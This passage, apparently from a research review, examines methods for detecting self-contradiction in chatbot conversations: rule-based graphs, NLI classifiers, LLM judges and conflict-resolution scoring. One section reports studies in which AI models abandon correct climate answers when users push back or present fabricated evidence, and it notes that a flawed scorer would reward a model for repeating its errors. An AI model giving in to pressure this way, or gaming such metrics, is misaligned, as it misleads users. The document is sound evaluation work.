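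Shil and Samui also describe the filter in two ways. They call the removal temporary in the main text, but in an appendix the program marks old facts as "user_deprecated" and excludes them. If the removal lasts for one turn, the old slogan returns to the comparison in the next, and the assistant can fail for using the new slogan the user asked for. A lasting mark avoids this, but a fact the program marks by mistake then stays out of every later comparison.

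The filter can go wrong when a message contains a marker but asks for no change, as in "Instead of guessing, tell me how long it takes." The outcome depends on how the program picks the facts to remove, and Shil and Samui name this step but don't give its rule. If the program picks none, the marker does no harm. If it links "how long it takes" to the stored crossing time, it removes the 40 minutes, and an unacknowledged switch to 55 minutes goes undetected. With a relevance of 0.80 and a consistency of 1.00, the turn would then score 0.90 instead of 0.40. Travellers often use these words without correcting anything, as in "Do I have to change boats?"

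"Actually, we'll take the night boat" has the opposite problem, because it is a real change without a listed marker. When the assistant replies that the crossing takes 55 minutes, the numeric check can flag a conflict with the day boat's 40. Adding "actually" to the list would fix this example but would also trigger the filter on "Does it actually take that long?"

In the third message, the assistant says, "I gave you the wrong figure earlier. The crossing takes 55 minutes." The filter searches only the user's message, so this open correction fails with a score of 0.40, just as a silent switch would. If the assistant had repeated the wrong figure, it would have scored 0.90. A developer who used these scores to choose or train a model would reward it for repeating its mistakes. The penalty can also recur, because the graph keeps both figures.

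A better filter would also search the assistant's reply and remove withdrawn facts from the assistant's commitment store. It should require the assistant to identify what was wrong, since a user can't tell from "Sorry for the confusion" and a new number which earlier answer to discard.

There is little evidence on how well the existing filter works. One of Shil and Samui's six diagnostic sessions tests it, with a user who uses the word "change" when asking for salmon instead of tacos as the main dish. They report no F1 for the filter and no result for the system without it, but they list misjudged revisions among its failures.

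### Giving in to pressure

Suppose the assistant correctly says that the crossing takes 40 minutes. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, it's 55", and the assistant writes, "You're right, I apologise. It takes 55 minutes." This reply has the form of an open correction, but it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and the user offered no evidence for the change.

UNESCO and University College London tested this behaviour in a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reposted UN News story, the researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models agreed with falsehoods,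 such as the claim that climate change is mainly due to something other than carbon dioxide. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. For example, if 35 of every 100 correct answers changed, about 28 would have changed at that point.

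The result doesn't show how any particular chatbot behaves because, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results by model. Illingworth then ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four times after the user said they were a climate scientist. This is a small test by one person, but it suggests the behaviour varies a lot between products.

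When an assistant openly gives in to the user, a contradiction detector should probably record a revision, because the assistant did withdraw its earlier statement. But the detector should label these cases separately so that developers don't mistake them for honest corrections. A simple rule could apply the label whenever an answer changes after a message that contains only disagreement or a claim of expertise. If eight in ten changes come at the first objection, as in the UNESCO experiment, this rule would cover most of them, provided the extractor identified both answers correctly.

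The rule can't detect fabricated evidence. "The operator's website says 55 minutes" looks the same whether or not it is true, and an assistant that accepts it may be behaving sensibly. The label also doesn't show that the new answer is worse. In a University of Arizona test of seven older models, four, including ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that never changed its answers would avoid surrender but keep all its mistakes, so a sensible test includes both good and bad objections. A\*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that similarly balances examples of positive and negative persuasion.

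### Asking the same closed question twice

In a planned test, a program can detect a changed answer without extracting any facts. It asks a closed question, such as "How long does the crossing take? (A) 40 minutes, (B) 55 minutes", and tells the model to reply with one letter. After the objection, it asks the same question again and compares the letters:

flip rate = questions with a different option the second time / questions asked twice

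A program can compare a model's multiple-choice answers before and after an objection exactly, without embeddings or a judge. If the options are shuffled between the two questions, the program has to compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters. The test also needs a control group in which the question is repeated without an objection, because a model can change its answer by chance. If 5% of answers change in the control group and 35% change after an objection, the objection accounts for about 30 percentage points.

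If the program has an answer key, it can also determine whether an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Otherwise, it can report only that the answer changed.

The method works less well for free text, which has no fixed options. After an objection, the assistant might write "Crossing times vary, and you may well be right", which abandons 40 minutes without adopting 55. ChatGPT did something similar in Illingworth's test when it stopped calling the claim false. A third option, "(C) It depends", would catch some of these retreats, but a model that gives way in the conversation might still choose A when forced to pick a letter.

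Closed questions also cover only the facts that a developer thought to ask about. A test on crossing times would miss the reversal about dogs. And the method requires a live model, so it can't check the transcript of a finished conversation. It is a good way to compare how easily models change their answers under pressure, but it can't replace a detector that works on ordinary replies.

### Facts that stop being true

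When the world changes, a detector needs dates to judge whether two statements conflict. One solution is to store each fact with the period in which it holds, from a start s to an end e. Two values of a single-valued relation then conflict only if they differ and their periods overlap:

v₁ ≠ v₂ and max(s₁, s₂) < min(e₁, e₂)

If the crossing takes 40 minutes from 1 April to 1 November and 55 minutes from 1 November to 1 April, the periods meet but don't overlap, so there is no conflict.

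The program also needs the date on which the assistant made each statement. Suppose the assistant says on 20 October that the crossing takes 40 minutes, and later says that it has taken 55 minutes since 1 November. The first answer was right when the assistant gave it, and the program can record that it stopped being true on 1 November. But if the assistant had given the first answer on 3 November, it would already have been out of date, and the two statements would conflict. SKG-Eval can't distinguish these cases because it stores only the turn number, which gives the order of the statements but not their dates.

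Most replies don't include dates, so the safest assumption is that an undated fact continues to hold until a later statement gives a reason for the change. "The crossing takes 55 minutes", with no explanation, then counts as a contradiction even if the timetable did change. That seems fair, since the user has no way of knowing about the new timetable either.

Some changes are harder to detect because nobody announces them. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, study what they call implicit conflicts, in which a user's new message makes an earlier belief about the user invalid without saying so. With m for the new message and b for the old belief, the condition resembles Ritter and colleagues' formula with background knowledge K:

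(K ∧ m) ⊨ ¬b

In addition, no message after the one that supported the belief may openly negate it, correct it or mark it as outdated.

In one kind of implicit conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, without saying they have moved. In the other kind, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball, so a cycling route is no longer good advice, although the message about the leg doesn't mention cycling or commuting. A list of markers, a search for "not" and a comparison of matching triples would miss this.

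STALE contains 400 such scenarios inside long chat histories, with three questions about each. One asks whether the old belief still holds. Another assumes that it does, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week. The best model answered 55.2% correctly, and models often accepted the outdated assumption. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer releases have since overtaken them, so current results may be better.

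STALE tests what an assistant remembers about its user, not whether the assistant contradicts itself, and it uses an LLM judge to grade the answers. But unannounced changes can also cause false alarms in a contradiction detector. Suppose the assistant tells a dog owner that the group's seats are on the lower deck. The user later writes "Rex is staying with my sister", and the assistant moves the seats to the upper deck. The new advice is correct, but a rule that allows each group only one deck will flag it. To avoid this, the detector would need a record that Rex is the dog and that the dog was the reason for the lower deck. A partial solution is to store the reason with the advice, so that a change in either prompts a review of the other.

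### Choosing which claim to keep

Once a program has found two conflicting claims, it may have to decide which one to keep. The Conflict Resolution Tracer, which Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built for teams of AI agents that share a memory, makes this choice by fixed rules. It gives each claim a score:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

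Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. Evidence depends mainly on the claim's source, which scores 1.00 for verified user input, 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's bare claim. This score is multiplied by the evidence's relevance. Trust is the share of the agent's earlier claims in the same subject area that proved correct, adjusted for the claims' age, and a new agent starts at 0.5. The program ignores how confident an agent says it is. If two claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, it abstains and keeps both.

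Suppose a day-old timetable record gives the crossing as 40 minutes, and a new agent now claims 55 without evidence. If both sources have a trust of 0.5 and all the evidence is fully relevant, the scores are:

- 40 minutes: (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.633
- 55 minutes: (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.600

The gap is 0.033, so the program abstains. If the record were only 12 hours old, its score would be 0.702 and it would win.

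The rules are less useful when one chatbot contradicts itself. Its two bare claims have the same evidence and trust scores, so only recency can separate them. With the default settings, the program abstains if the claims are less than about 5.6 hours apart and otherwise keeps the newer one. The high score for user input could also make the pressure problem worse, because users are a good source for their own plans but not necessarily for a ferry's speed. If the agent cites the user's objection as verified evidence for the 55-minute figure, that claim scores 0.833 and beats the timetable.

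Jlassi and colleagues compared these rules with keeping the latest claim. With the rules, the share of decisions that chose a wrong claim when the right one was available fell from 12.2% to 3.9% on a question-answering test and from 23.3% to 12.7% on a synthetic memory test. But the program also decided far fewer cases, 21% instead of 89% on the first test and 58% instead of 97% on the second. If every abstention counts as an error, it got 39.9% of the synthetic cases right, compared with 56.8% for keeping the latest claim. The rules are worth using if a wrong entry in memory does more harm than an unresolved one.

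None of this detects contradictions in text, because each claim comes with a memory address already assigned. The formal definition counts any second claim at an occupied address as a conflict. Read literally, it would count "40 minutes" and "two-thirds of an hour" as a conflict if they shared an address. It would also miss the conflict between "40 minutes" and "55 minutes" if an agent filed them under "crossing time" and "journey length". Whoever assigns the addresses has already decided which claims are about the same thing, and a contradiction detector would have to work that out from the text.

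A detector also doesn't need to decide which of two conflicting claims is correct. Even if a program correctly keeps the 40-minute figure, the assistant still gave the user two incompatible answers. Detection should therefore come before resolution, or at least use a memory that keeps the rejected claims. The Conflict Resolution Tracer archives them, but a system that overwrites the old figure loses the evidence that the assistant changed its answer.

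## Classifiers trained to recognise contradiction

SKG-Eval detects only the kinds of conflict its developers wrote rules for. If an assistant says "Dogs are allowed on board" and later "You'll have to leave your pet at home", the rules will probably miss the conflict because the second statement contains no listed negation marker or opposite. A trained classifier is more likely to catch it because it learns from thousands of labelled sentence pairs. The usual choice is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it or does neither.

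### From two texts to three probabilities

An NLI classifier takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and calculates a raw score for each of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means that it conflicts with the premise, and neutral covers everything else. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

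P(label k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For "The crossing takes 40 minutes" and "The crossing takes 55 minutes", the scores might be 0.5 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and 3.0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the pair.

Most of the classifiers below are general language models, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that developers trained further on labelled pairs. They usually read both texts together, so they can relate the "40" in one to the "55" in the other. An embedding model, by contrast, reduces each text to a list of numbers before the two are compared.

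After training, the classifier's weights stay fixed. It can replace an LLM judge because it needs no prompt and writes no answer that a program has to interpret. But its decisions still come from a learned model, so its false alarms are harder to fix than those from a list of opposites, where a developer can find and delete the entry responsible. With a classifier, the developer can only change the threshold or the training examples, which may not remove the error. The quality of the examples therefore matters a great deal.

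### Labels made from triples

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a large set of examples from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people play characters described by a few short sentences. Annotators wrote a triple for each of 10,832 such sentences, for example (i, have_pet, dog). A program then linked chat messages to the triples, mainly by looking for the same object in the text, and labelled pairs of sentences by comparing their triples:

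| Label | Relation between the triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Identical | Two sentences about liking chess |
| Neutral | Independent facts | Owning a car; owning pets |
| Contradiction | Opposite relations | Disliking cooking; liking to cook |
| Contradiction | Incompatible objects | Being short; being 7 feet tall |
| Contradiction | Different numbers | Having 3 sisters; having 4 sisters |

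This produced 310,110 training pairs. The best classifier, ESIM, labelled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly, and 92.5% of those whose labels human annotators had confirmed. Another classifier, InferSent, labelled 90.0% of the confirmed pairs correctly when trained on dialogue, but only 47.0% when trained on image captions.

When ESIM received the triples instead of the sentences, its accuracy rose to 99.7%. As evidence for comparing triples, this result is partly circular, because Welleck and colleagues had used those triples to create the labels, so the model only had to learn the rules they had used. It still suggests that most of the difficulty lies in extracting the right triple from a sentence.

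The dataset also defines contradiction loosely, to include any pair of statements that the same character is unlikely to make. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory, although a few people are both. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn to flag statements that can both be true.

### Pairs of messages or the whole conversation

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions in longer conversations. Crowdworkers continued part of an existing dialogue so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said, then marked the earlier messages involved. The dataset has 17,713 contradictory dialogues and as many consistent ones. Three other annotators confirmed each contradiction in the validation and test sets.

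Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using a classifier. It can read the whole earlier conversation as one text, or it can compare the last message, uₙ, with each earlier message by the same speaker and keep the highest probability:

P(contradiction) = maxᵢ f(uᵢ, uₙ)

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa after training on DECODE. The second test consists of 764 conversations between people and bots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself.

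| Test | Whole conversation | Pairs of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations with bots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

For the last test, Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the final one contradicted, so the correct answer became "no contradiction". The classifier that read whole conversations still flagged about two-thirds of these conversations. It had probably learned to recognise the style people use when they contradict something on purpose, and bots don't write in that style. Comparing pairs of messages also shows which earlier message caused the flag. On the dialogues written by people, the pair method got both the verdict and the full set of conflicting messages right 80.9% of the time.

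These tests contain equal numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues, but contradictions are much rarer in normal use. Nie and colleagues also ran the pair method on every bot message in the original conversations, where only 381 of 8,933 were contradictory. Recall was 74.3%, but precision was 23.9%, which implies that roughly 900 of about 1,180 flags were false. Even this sample probably contains more contradictions than ordinary chat, because some crowdworkers had instructions to provoke them.

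A detector this imprecise can still be useful for comparing bots. Across the bots in the study, the average contradiction score correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions. But the scores become misleading if a developer also uses the detector to choose replies. When Nie and colleagues picked the least contradictory of 40 candidate replies, the share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human annotators judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%.

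### What the user asked

Comparing only the assistant's messages leaves out the user's questions, which a short answer may depend on. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks a bot whether it likes noodles, and the bot answers that it loves rice. The user then asks "Don't you like noodles?" and the bot replies that it dislikes them, in Chinese wording that leaves out the object. The bot has been consistent, but "I love to eat rice" and "I dislike" seem to conflict when read without the questions. In another conversation, the user asks which animals the bot likes, and the bot answers "Dogs, cats" but later says that it dislikes cats. Without the user's question, these two replies would not contradict each other.

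CDConv contains 11,660 Chinese conversations of two turns each, 4,351 of them with a contradiction. Zheng and colleagues wrote programs that tried to make two chatbots contradict themselves by rephrasing a question, reversing it or asking about something already mentioned. The most effective method was asking about a detail the user had just given. In one case, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, then asks when they bloom, and the bot replies that it doesn't know. CDConv labels this a contradiction, although it is closer to forgetting.

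RoBERTa classified 75.7% of the conversations correctly when given only the bot's two replies, and 78.6% when also given the user's messages. Adding these messages also raised F1 for conflicts with the earlier conversation from 0.634 to 0.709. A set of three classifiers, each given the messages most relevant to one kind of fault, reached an overall accuracy of 80.4%.

Reading the whole conversation gave better results than comparing pairs on both CDConv and DECODE when the test dialogues resembled the training dialogues. DECODE favours pairs because they did better when the classifier moved to conversations with bots. CDConv has no such change between training and test, and its conversations are so short that reading them in full adds only two user messages. A reasonable compromise is to compare pairs but first combine each short answer with its question, as D-SMART's condensing step does.

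### Contradictions that models wrote

Contradictions that people write on request may differ from those a language model makes. Sato, Akama and colleagues therefore collected 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies from eight models for *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024). Each reply answers a follow-up question that asks for more detail about something already said on the model's side of the conversation. Three people judged each reply. It counted as contradictory if at least two found a conflict, and as consistent only if all three found none.

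The models' contradictions were often ambiguous. In one conversation, a speaker had had a promising interview, and the model's reply was that it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction in a model's reply, the other two agreed 30.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for DECODE's human-written replies.

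Sato and colleagues trained one detector on about half of DECODE and another on the same amount of their own data. The DECODE detector was 95.2% accurate on human-written dialogues but only 54.0% to 65.5% accurate on the models' replies, where guessing gives 50%. The second detector was 69.0% to 80.0% accurate on those replies, even though its training data included no output from the model under test.

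The way Sato and colleagues collected the replies exaggerates this difference. To find contradictions efficiently, they had each model write 100 candidate replies and kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector rated most likely to be contradictory. Even the consistent replies in the test set had therefore scored higher than their alternatives, which made them unusually hard for a similar detector. Nie and colleagues' conversations with bots are a fairer comparison because they were not selected this way. The new detector scored 78.7% on them and the DECODE detector 74.9%. A detector trained on all of DECODE did better than both, at 82.9%, which Sato and colleagues attribute to the similarity between those conversations and DECODE's.

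Training on model-written contradictions probably helps, but by less than the main figures suggest. It is also unclear how well either detector would work on current assistants, because only 113 of the contradictory replies came from ChatGPT and the rest from older or weaker models. The subject matter differs too. A ferry assistant mostly states facts about ferries, while *MoCoRP* (2025) notes that research with datasets like Dialogue NLI and DECODE has concentrated on keeping a chatbot consistent with its assigned character.

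### Shortcuts and other weaknesses

A classifier can score well by using shortcuts that work on its training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers treated shared words as a sign of entailment. They built a test, HANS, from sentence pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT wrongly labelled every pair with swapped roles as entailment, although it had scored well on an ordinary test. A detector with this fault would treat "The Aurora tows the Borealis" and "The Borealis tows the Aurora" as agreeing.

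The training data helps explain the error. BERT had learned from MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs. In 2,158 MNLI examples, the second sentence reused words from the first and followed from it, but in only 261 did it reuse them without following. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked. A model could therefore keep treating reused words as a sign that the second sentence follows, and learn only that an unmatched "not" means contradiction. That would produce the same false alarms as SKG-Eval's negation check, for instance on "increases" and "does not decrease".

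The four models in the experiment date from 2019 or earlier, and McCoy and colleagues found that adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem. Current classifiers may therefore not make the same mistakes. Developers should still test them on swapped roles and negated opposites, since a classifier can get these wrong and still have a high average score.

Dialogue NLI includes 10,000 training examples with a changed number, so a classifier can learn that "3 sisters" and "4 sisters" conflict, but it is less likely to work out a number that the text doesn't state. In a CDConv conversation, a bot says that it works two or three hours a day and later gives its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. Detecting the contradiction requires calculating that the second answer means ten hours, and the classifiers missed it.

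Longer conversations produce more false alarms because each new reply is compared with more earlier ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent. If a new reply is consistent with all 50 earlier replies, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Raising the threshold for flagging a pair lowers this chance, but the classifier then misses more real contradictions.

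Most of those pairs are also unrelated, such as one statement about dogs and another about the fare. The correct label is neutral, but a classifier trained on few unrelated pairs may label them as contradictions. Dialogue NLI's training data therefore includes greetings and other irrelevant messages. Sato and colleagues similarly paired consistent replies with randomly chosen earlier messages by the same speaker. Neither study measured how much this helped.

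### The argument for structured comparison

Shil and Samui argue that SKG-Eval should find more contradictions than an NLI classifier in three situations, though they don't claim it is always better. They support the argument with a short proof sketch rather than an experiment.

Shil and Samui argue that a rule has an advantage when two claims differ only in a number, such as water boiling at 100°C and at 90°C, because the shared words dominate a text model's representation while the rule compares the numbers directly. This fits the evidence on embeddings, but a classifier that reads both sentences together can learn to focus on the numbers. The rule's advantage is more certain when the values need conversion or arithmetic, provided that someone has written code for it, which SKG-Eval's published rules don't include.

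They also argue that an early statement may not fit in the text a classifier can read at once. This is a problem if the classifier reads the whole conversation, but not if it compares pairs of messages, as Nie and colleagues' better method does. However, false alarms accumulate across pairs, and SKG-Eval reduces them by comparing only facts that share a node.

The last situation is a pair of opposites in different wording, such as "increases" and "reduces". This could equally be a reason to prefer the classifier, because a classifier can learn opposites that nobody listed, while SKG-Eval recognises only those on its list.

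Shil and Samui did not test any of these three claims separately. Their results for individual types of contradiction include LLM judges but no NLI classifier. In the one direct comparison, agreement with human ratings fell when a classifier replaced SKG-Eval's rules, but this doesn't show which contradictions either method found. Also, their argument is about recall, while the larger problem for classifiers in the DECODE experiment was precision.

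### Legal documents

In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence of low precision. They generated 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and had a language model insert contradictions, some within one document and some between two. For each sentence, a program used embeddings to find up to five similar ones. GPT-4o and an NLI classifier trained on MNLI each judged the pairs, and a hybrid system combined their verdicts, following the more confident model when they disagreed.

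| Contradictions | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a document | NLI only | 41.0% | 37.3% | 81.6% | 51.2% |
| Within a document | LLM only | 81.0% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 75.3% |
| Within a document | Hybrid | 92.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Between documents | NLI only | 36.3% | 16.0% | 66.7% | 25.9% |
| Between documents | LLM only | 66.7% | 31.9% | 88.2% | 46.9% |
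| Between documents | Hybrid | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% | 70.9% |

The percentages imply that 51 of the 306 pairs between documents were real contradictions, and that the NLI classifier flagged about 212 pairs to find 34 of them. A program that flagged nothing would have been right on 83% of the pairs. The classifier's precision was low even though the embedding search had already removed most unrelated sentences.

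Sentences on a similar topic can describe different things. One document stated that summaries go automatically to the opposing party after submission, and that two people must approve them before submission. The hybrid system flagged these statements as contradictory, but they describe successive steps in one process. The system could make the same error if an assistant said that passengers receive a ticket after paying and must choose a sailing before paying.

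Mantravadi and colleagues built the test from all the pairs their detectors flagged, plus the contradictions they inserted themselves. The test therefore leaves out any accidental contradiction that every detector missed, so the recall figures may be too high. This doesn't affect precision, which depends only on the flagged pairs.

For a chatbot, the results within a document are more relevant, since all the statements come from one source. Even there, nearly two-thirds of the NLI classifier's flags were false. The classifier had no special training on legal text, and chat replies are usually shorter and simpler than contract clauses, so one trained on dialogue might do better. The hybrid system is much more precise but depends on an LLM judge. Rules that check whether two statements have the same subject and conditions could do part of the judge's job, although Mantravadi and colleagues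 didn't test this.

### A graph of the whole conversation

*Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) trains a classifier that represents a conversation as a graph. Each message is a node with an embedding, and links connect consecutive messages and messages that mention the same entity. A neural network passes information along these links, so a late message can affect the representation of an early one. It then combines all the nodes and assigns the conversation one of six labels, including factual, reasoning error and incoherence.

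On DiaHalu, a set of conversations labelled for hallucinations, the standard version distinguished faulty conversations from sound ones with 61.3% accuracy, and a version without the links between consecutive messages reached 62.2%. An earlier graph method had a lower accuracy, 43.4%, but a higher F1, 0.603 compared with 0.531 for the standard version and 0.584 for the version without links. The earlier method is a weak baseline, because a program that flagged every conversation would get almost exactly the same scores if 43% of the conversations were faulty.

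The standard version's F1 was 0.02 on incoherence, the category closest to self-contradiction. Rathore and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training examples. Using a single embedding for a whole message may also contribute, because it can easily lose a "not" or a changed number.

The classifier gives each message an attention weight, which shows how much it contributed to the combined representation. In one conversation about an invented Harvard professor, the highest weights fell on the messages that introduced him and described his work, but the classifier still labelled the conversation factual. The weights also don't show which two statements conflict. The system doesn't use an LLM judge, but it does use an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to find the entities. For detecting contradictions in dialogue, it is currently less useful than comparing pairs of messages.

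## Precision and recall compared with LLM judges

Shil and Samui designed SKG-Eval as an alternative to LLM judges. In their own tests on SKG-PROBE, a set of dialogues with planted conflicts, it reached a mean F1 of 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o reading the whole conversation. Other experiments are more favourable to judges. Newer models find more contradictions than GPT-4o, and a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question in its prompt.

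| Method | Changed number | Opposites | Negation | Two kinds of drift | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKG-Eval | 71 | 77 | 89 | 80, 82 | 79.8 |
| SKG-Eval without the numeric check | 49 | 76 | 88 | 79, 81 | 74.6 |
| SKG-Eval without the antonym check | 71 | 53 | 87 | 78, 80 | 73.8 |
| SKG-Eval without the negation check | 70 | 75 | 41 | 75, 79 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 47 | 59 | 62 | 64, 70 | 60.4 |
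| GPT-4o, latest exchange only | 34 | 47 | 49 | 51, 58 | 47.8 |

Removing a check from SKG-Eval mainly lowers its score on the conflicts that check covers. Without its numeric check, SKG-Eval scores 49 on changed numbers, about the same as GPT-4o. Without the checks for opposites and negation, it does worse than GPT-4o on those conflicts. Much of its lead therefore comes from having a rule for each kind of conflict in the test, and real conversations also contain conflicts that none of its rules cover.

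Changed numbers are SKG-Eval's weakest category, although comparing two numbers is easy for a program. Extraction and subject matching are again the likely causes.

### A test built around the rules

SKG-PROBE has six sessions. Five contain a fault that one of SKG-Eval's checks should catch, and the sixth tests the revision filter. The faults closely match the rules in those checks. In one session, "Watering increases soil moisture" becomes "Watering decreases soil moisture", and increase/decrease is a pair on SKG-Eval's list of opposites. "Watering dries out the soil" would have been a harder test. In another session, washing dishes and later sweeping the floor is labeled a fault, so a judge that correctly finds no contradiction there loses points.

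Shil and Samui don't say how many test cases they used. With only one planted conflict of each type, a detector that catches it gets an F1 of 100 with no false alarms, 67 with one and 50 with two, and a detector that misses it gets 0. Scores such as 71 and 89 are impossible with one conflict per type, so the results must come from more than the six sessions.

They also report only F1, although they describe precision and recall as part of the evaluation. An F1 of about 80 could mean 93% precision and 70% recall, or the reverse. This matters to a developer because the first detector would miss 30% of contradictions, while the second would raise many more false alarms.

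F1 also depends on the proportion of test cases that contain a conflict. A program that flags every case scores 67 if half of them contain one, which is higher than GPT-4o's 60.4, but only 33 if a fifth do. Without knowing the proportion of conflicts, it is hard to tell whether 60.4 is a poor score or a fair one. GPT-4o scored 47.8 when given only the latest question and reply, with no earlier statement to compare, so part of its score must come from guessing or from clues in the wording.

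### A rating instead of a search

Shil and Samui asked GPT-4o to rate each reply from 1 to 5, not to look for contradictions, and the judge returns only the number. A reply gets a 1 if it is "irrelevant, contradictory with the conversation, or factually wrong", a 3 if it addresses the question but has weaknesses or minor inconsistencies, and a 5 if it is excellent.

If an assistant has said that a ferry crossing takes 40 minutes and now says 55, a judge could notice the conflict and still give the reply a 3 because it answers the question. To calculate F1, Shil and Samui had to convert the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, but they don't report the cutoff they used. If only a 1 or a 2 counts as a flag, that 3 is scored as a miss even though the judge noticed the contradiction.

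Judges also differ in how far they lower a rating for the same fault. Tang and colleagues had 21 models rate paired conversations from 1 to 10, with a fault planted in one conversation of each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the faulty ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than 1 point.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that models often answer badly. Fifty of them test self-coherence, which means staying consistent with earlier replies. In one, the assistant has explained that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that the device is connected and asks whether choosing a book is the only step left. Most leading models of the time said yes, contradicting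 the earlier instructions.

When an LLM judge received the whole conversation and general criteria for a pass or fail, its verdicts on the self-coherence replies matched people's only 31% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the judge instead received the final reply and a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation. Across all four categories in the benchmark, the same change raised agreement from 37% to 94%.

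The judge's 31% agreement with people is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, probably because the judge accepted most of the faulty replies. People passed about 25% of the self-coherence replies from the six models in the study, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with them about 25% of the time.

The 94% result shows that the same kind of model can be very reliable with a narrow prompt even if it is very unreliable with a general one. Shil and Samui's rating prompt is much closer to the general kind. The result doesn't show that a judge can find contradictions in a new conversation, because the person who wrote the question already knew what to look for.

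A judge can also detect a fault without the evaluation recording it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The LLM judge could mark a reply down for intent, brand voice or personalization, but had no category for losing track of the conversation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected faults. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed all but one of them under brand voice.

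The company's automatic release check used neither the notes nor the scores, so it failed none of the 220 conversations. It had also flagged nothing in an earlier batch of 100, in which a human reviewer had confirmed 23 defects. The check's recall on that batch was therefore zero, although the judge often detected such problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the notes were false alarms, so the judge's precision is unknown.

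### Agreement with human ratings

SKG-Eval's scores also correlate more strongly than GPT-4o's with human ratings of a conversation's overall quality. Shil and Samui used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. On conversations based on MultiChallenge, the correlation with human ratings was 0.74 for SKG-Eval and 0.61 for GPT-4o with the full history. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the figures were 0.73 and 0.66.

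SKG-Eval's correlation on MultiChallenge was 0.65 when an NLI classifier replaced its contradiction rules, still above GPT-4o's 0.61. The rules therefore account for about two-thirds of SKG-Eval's lead over GPT-4o there, and other parts of the system account for the rest. Shil and Samui don't name the classifier, so a better one might have come closer to matching the rules.

The instructions favoured SKG-Eval, because Shil and Samui told the human raters to emphasize consistency across long conversations and the severity of contradictions, while GPT-4o's prompt gave consistency no special weight. SKG-Eval can also compare a reply with a reference answer when one is available, but GPT-4o's prompt doesn't include one. This was probably a smaller advantage, because SKG-Eval still reached 0.70 when it compared replies only with the user's message.

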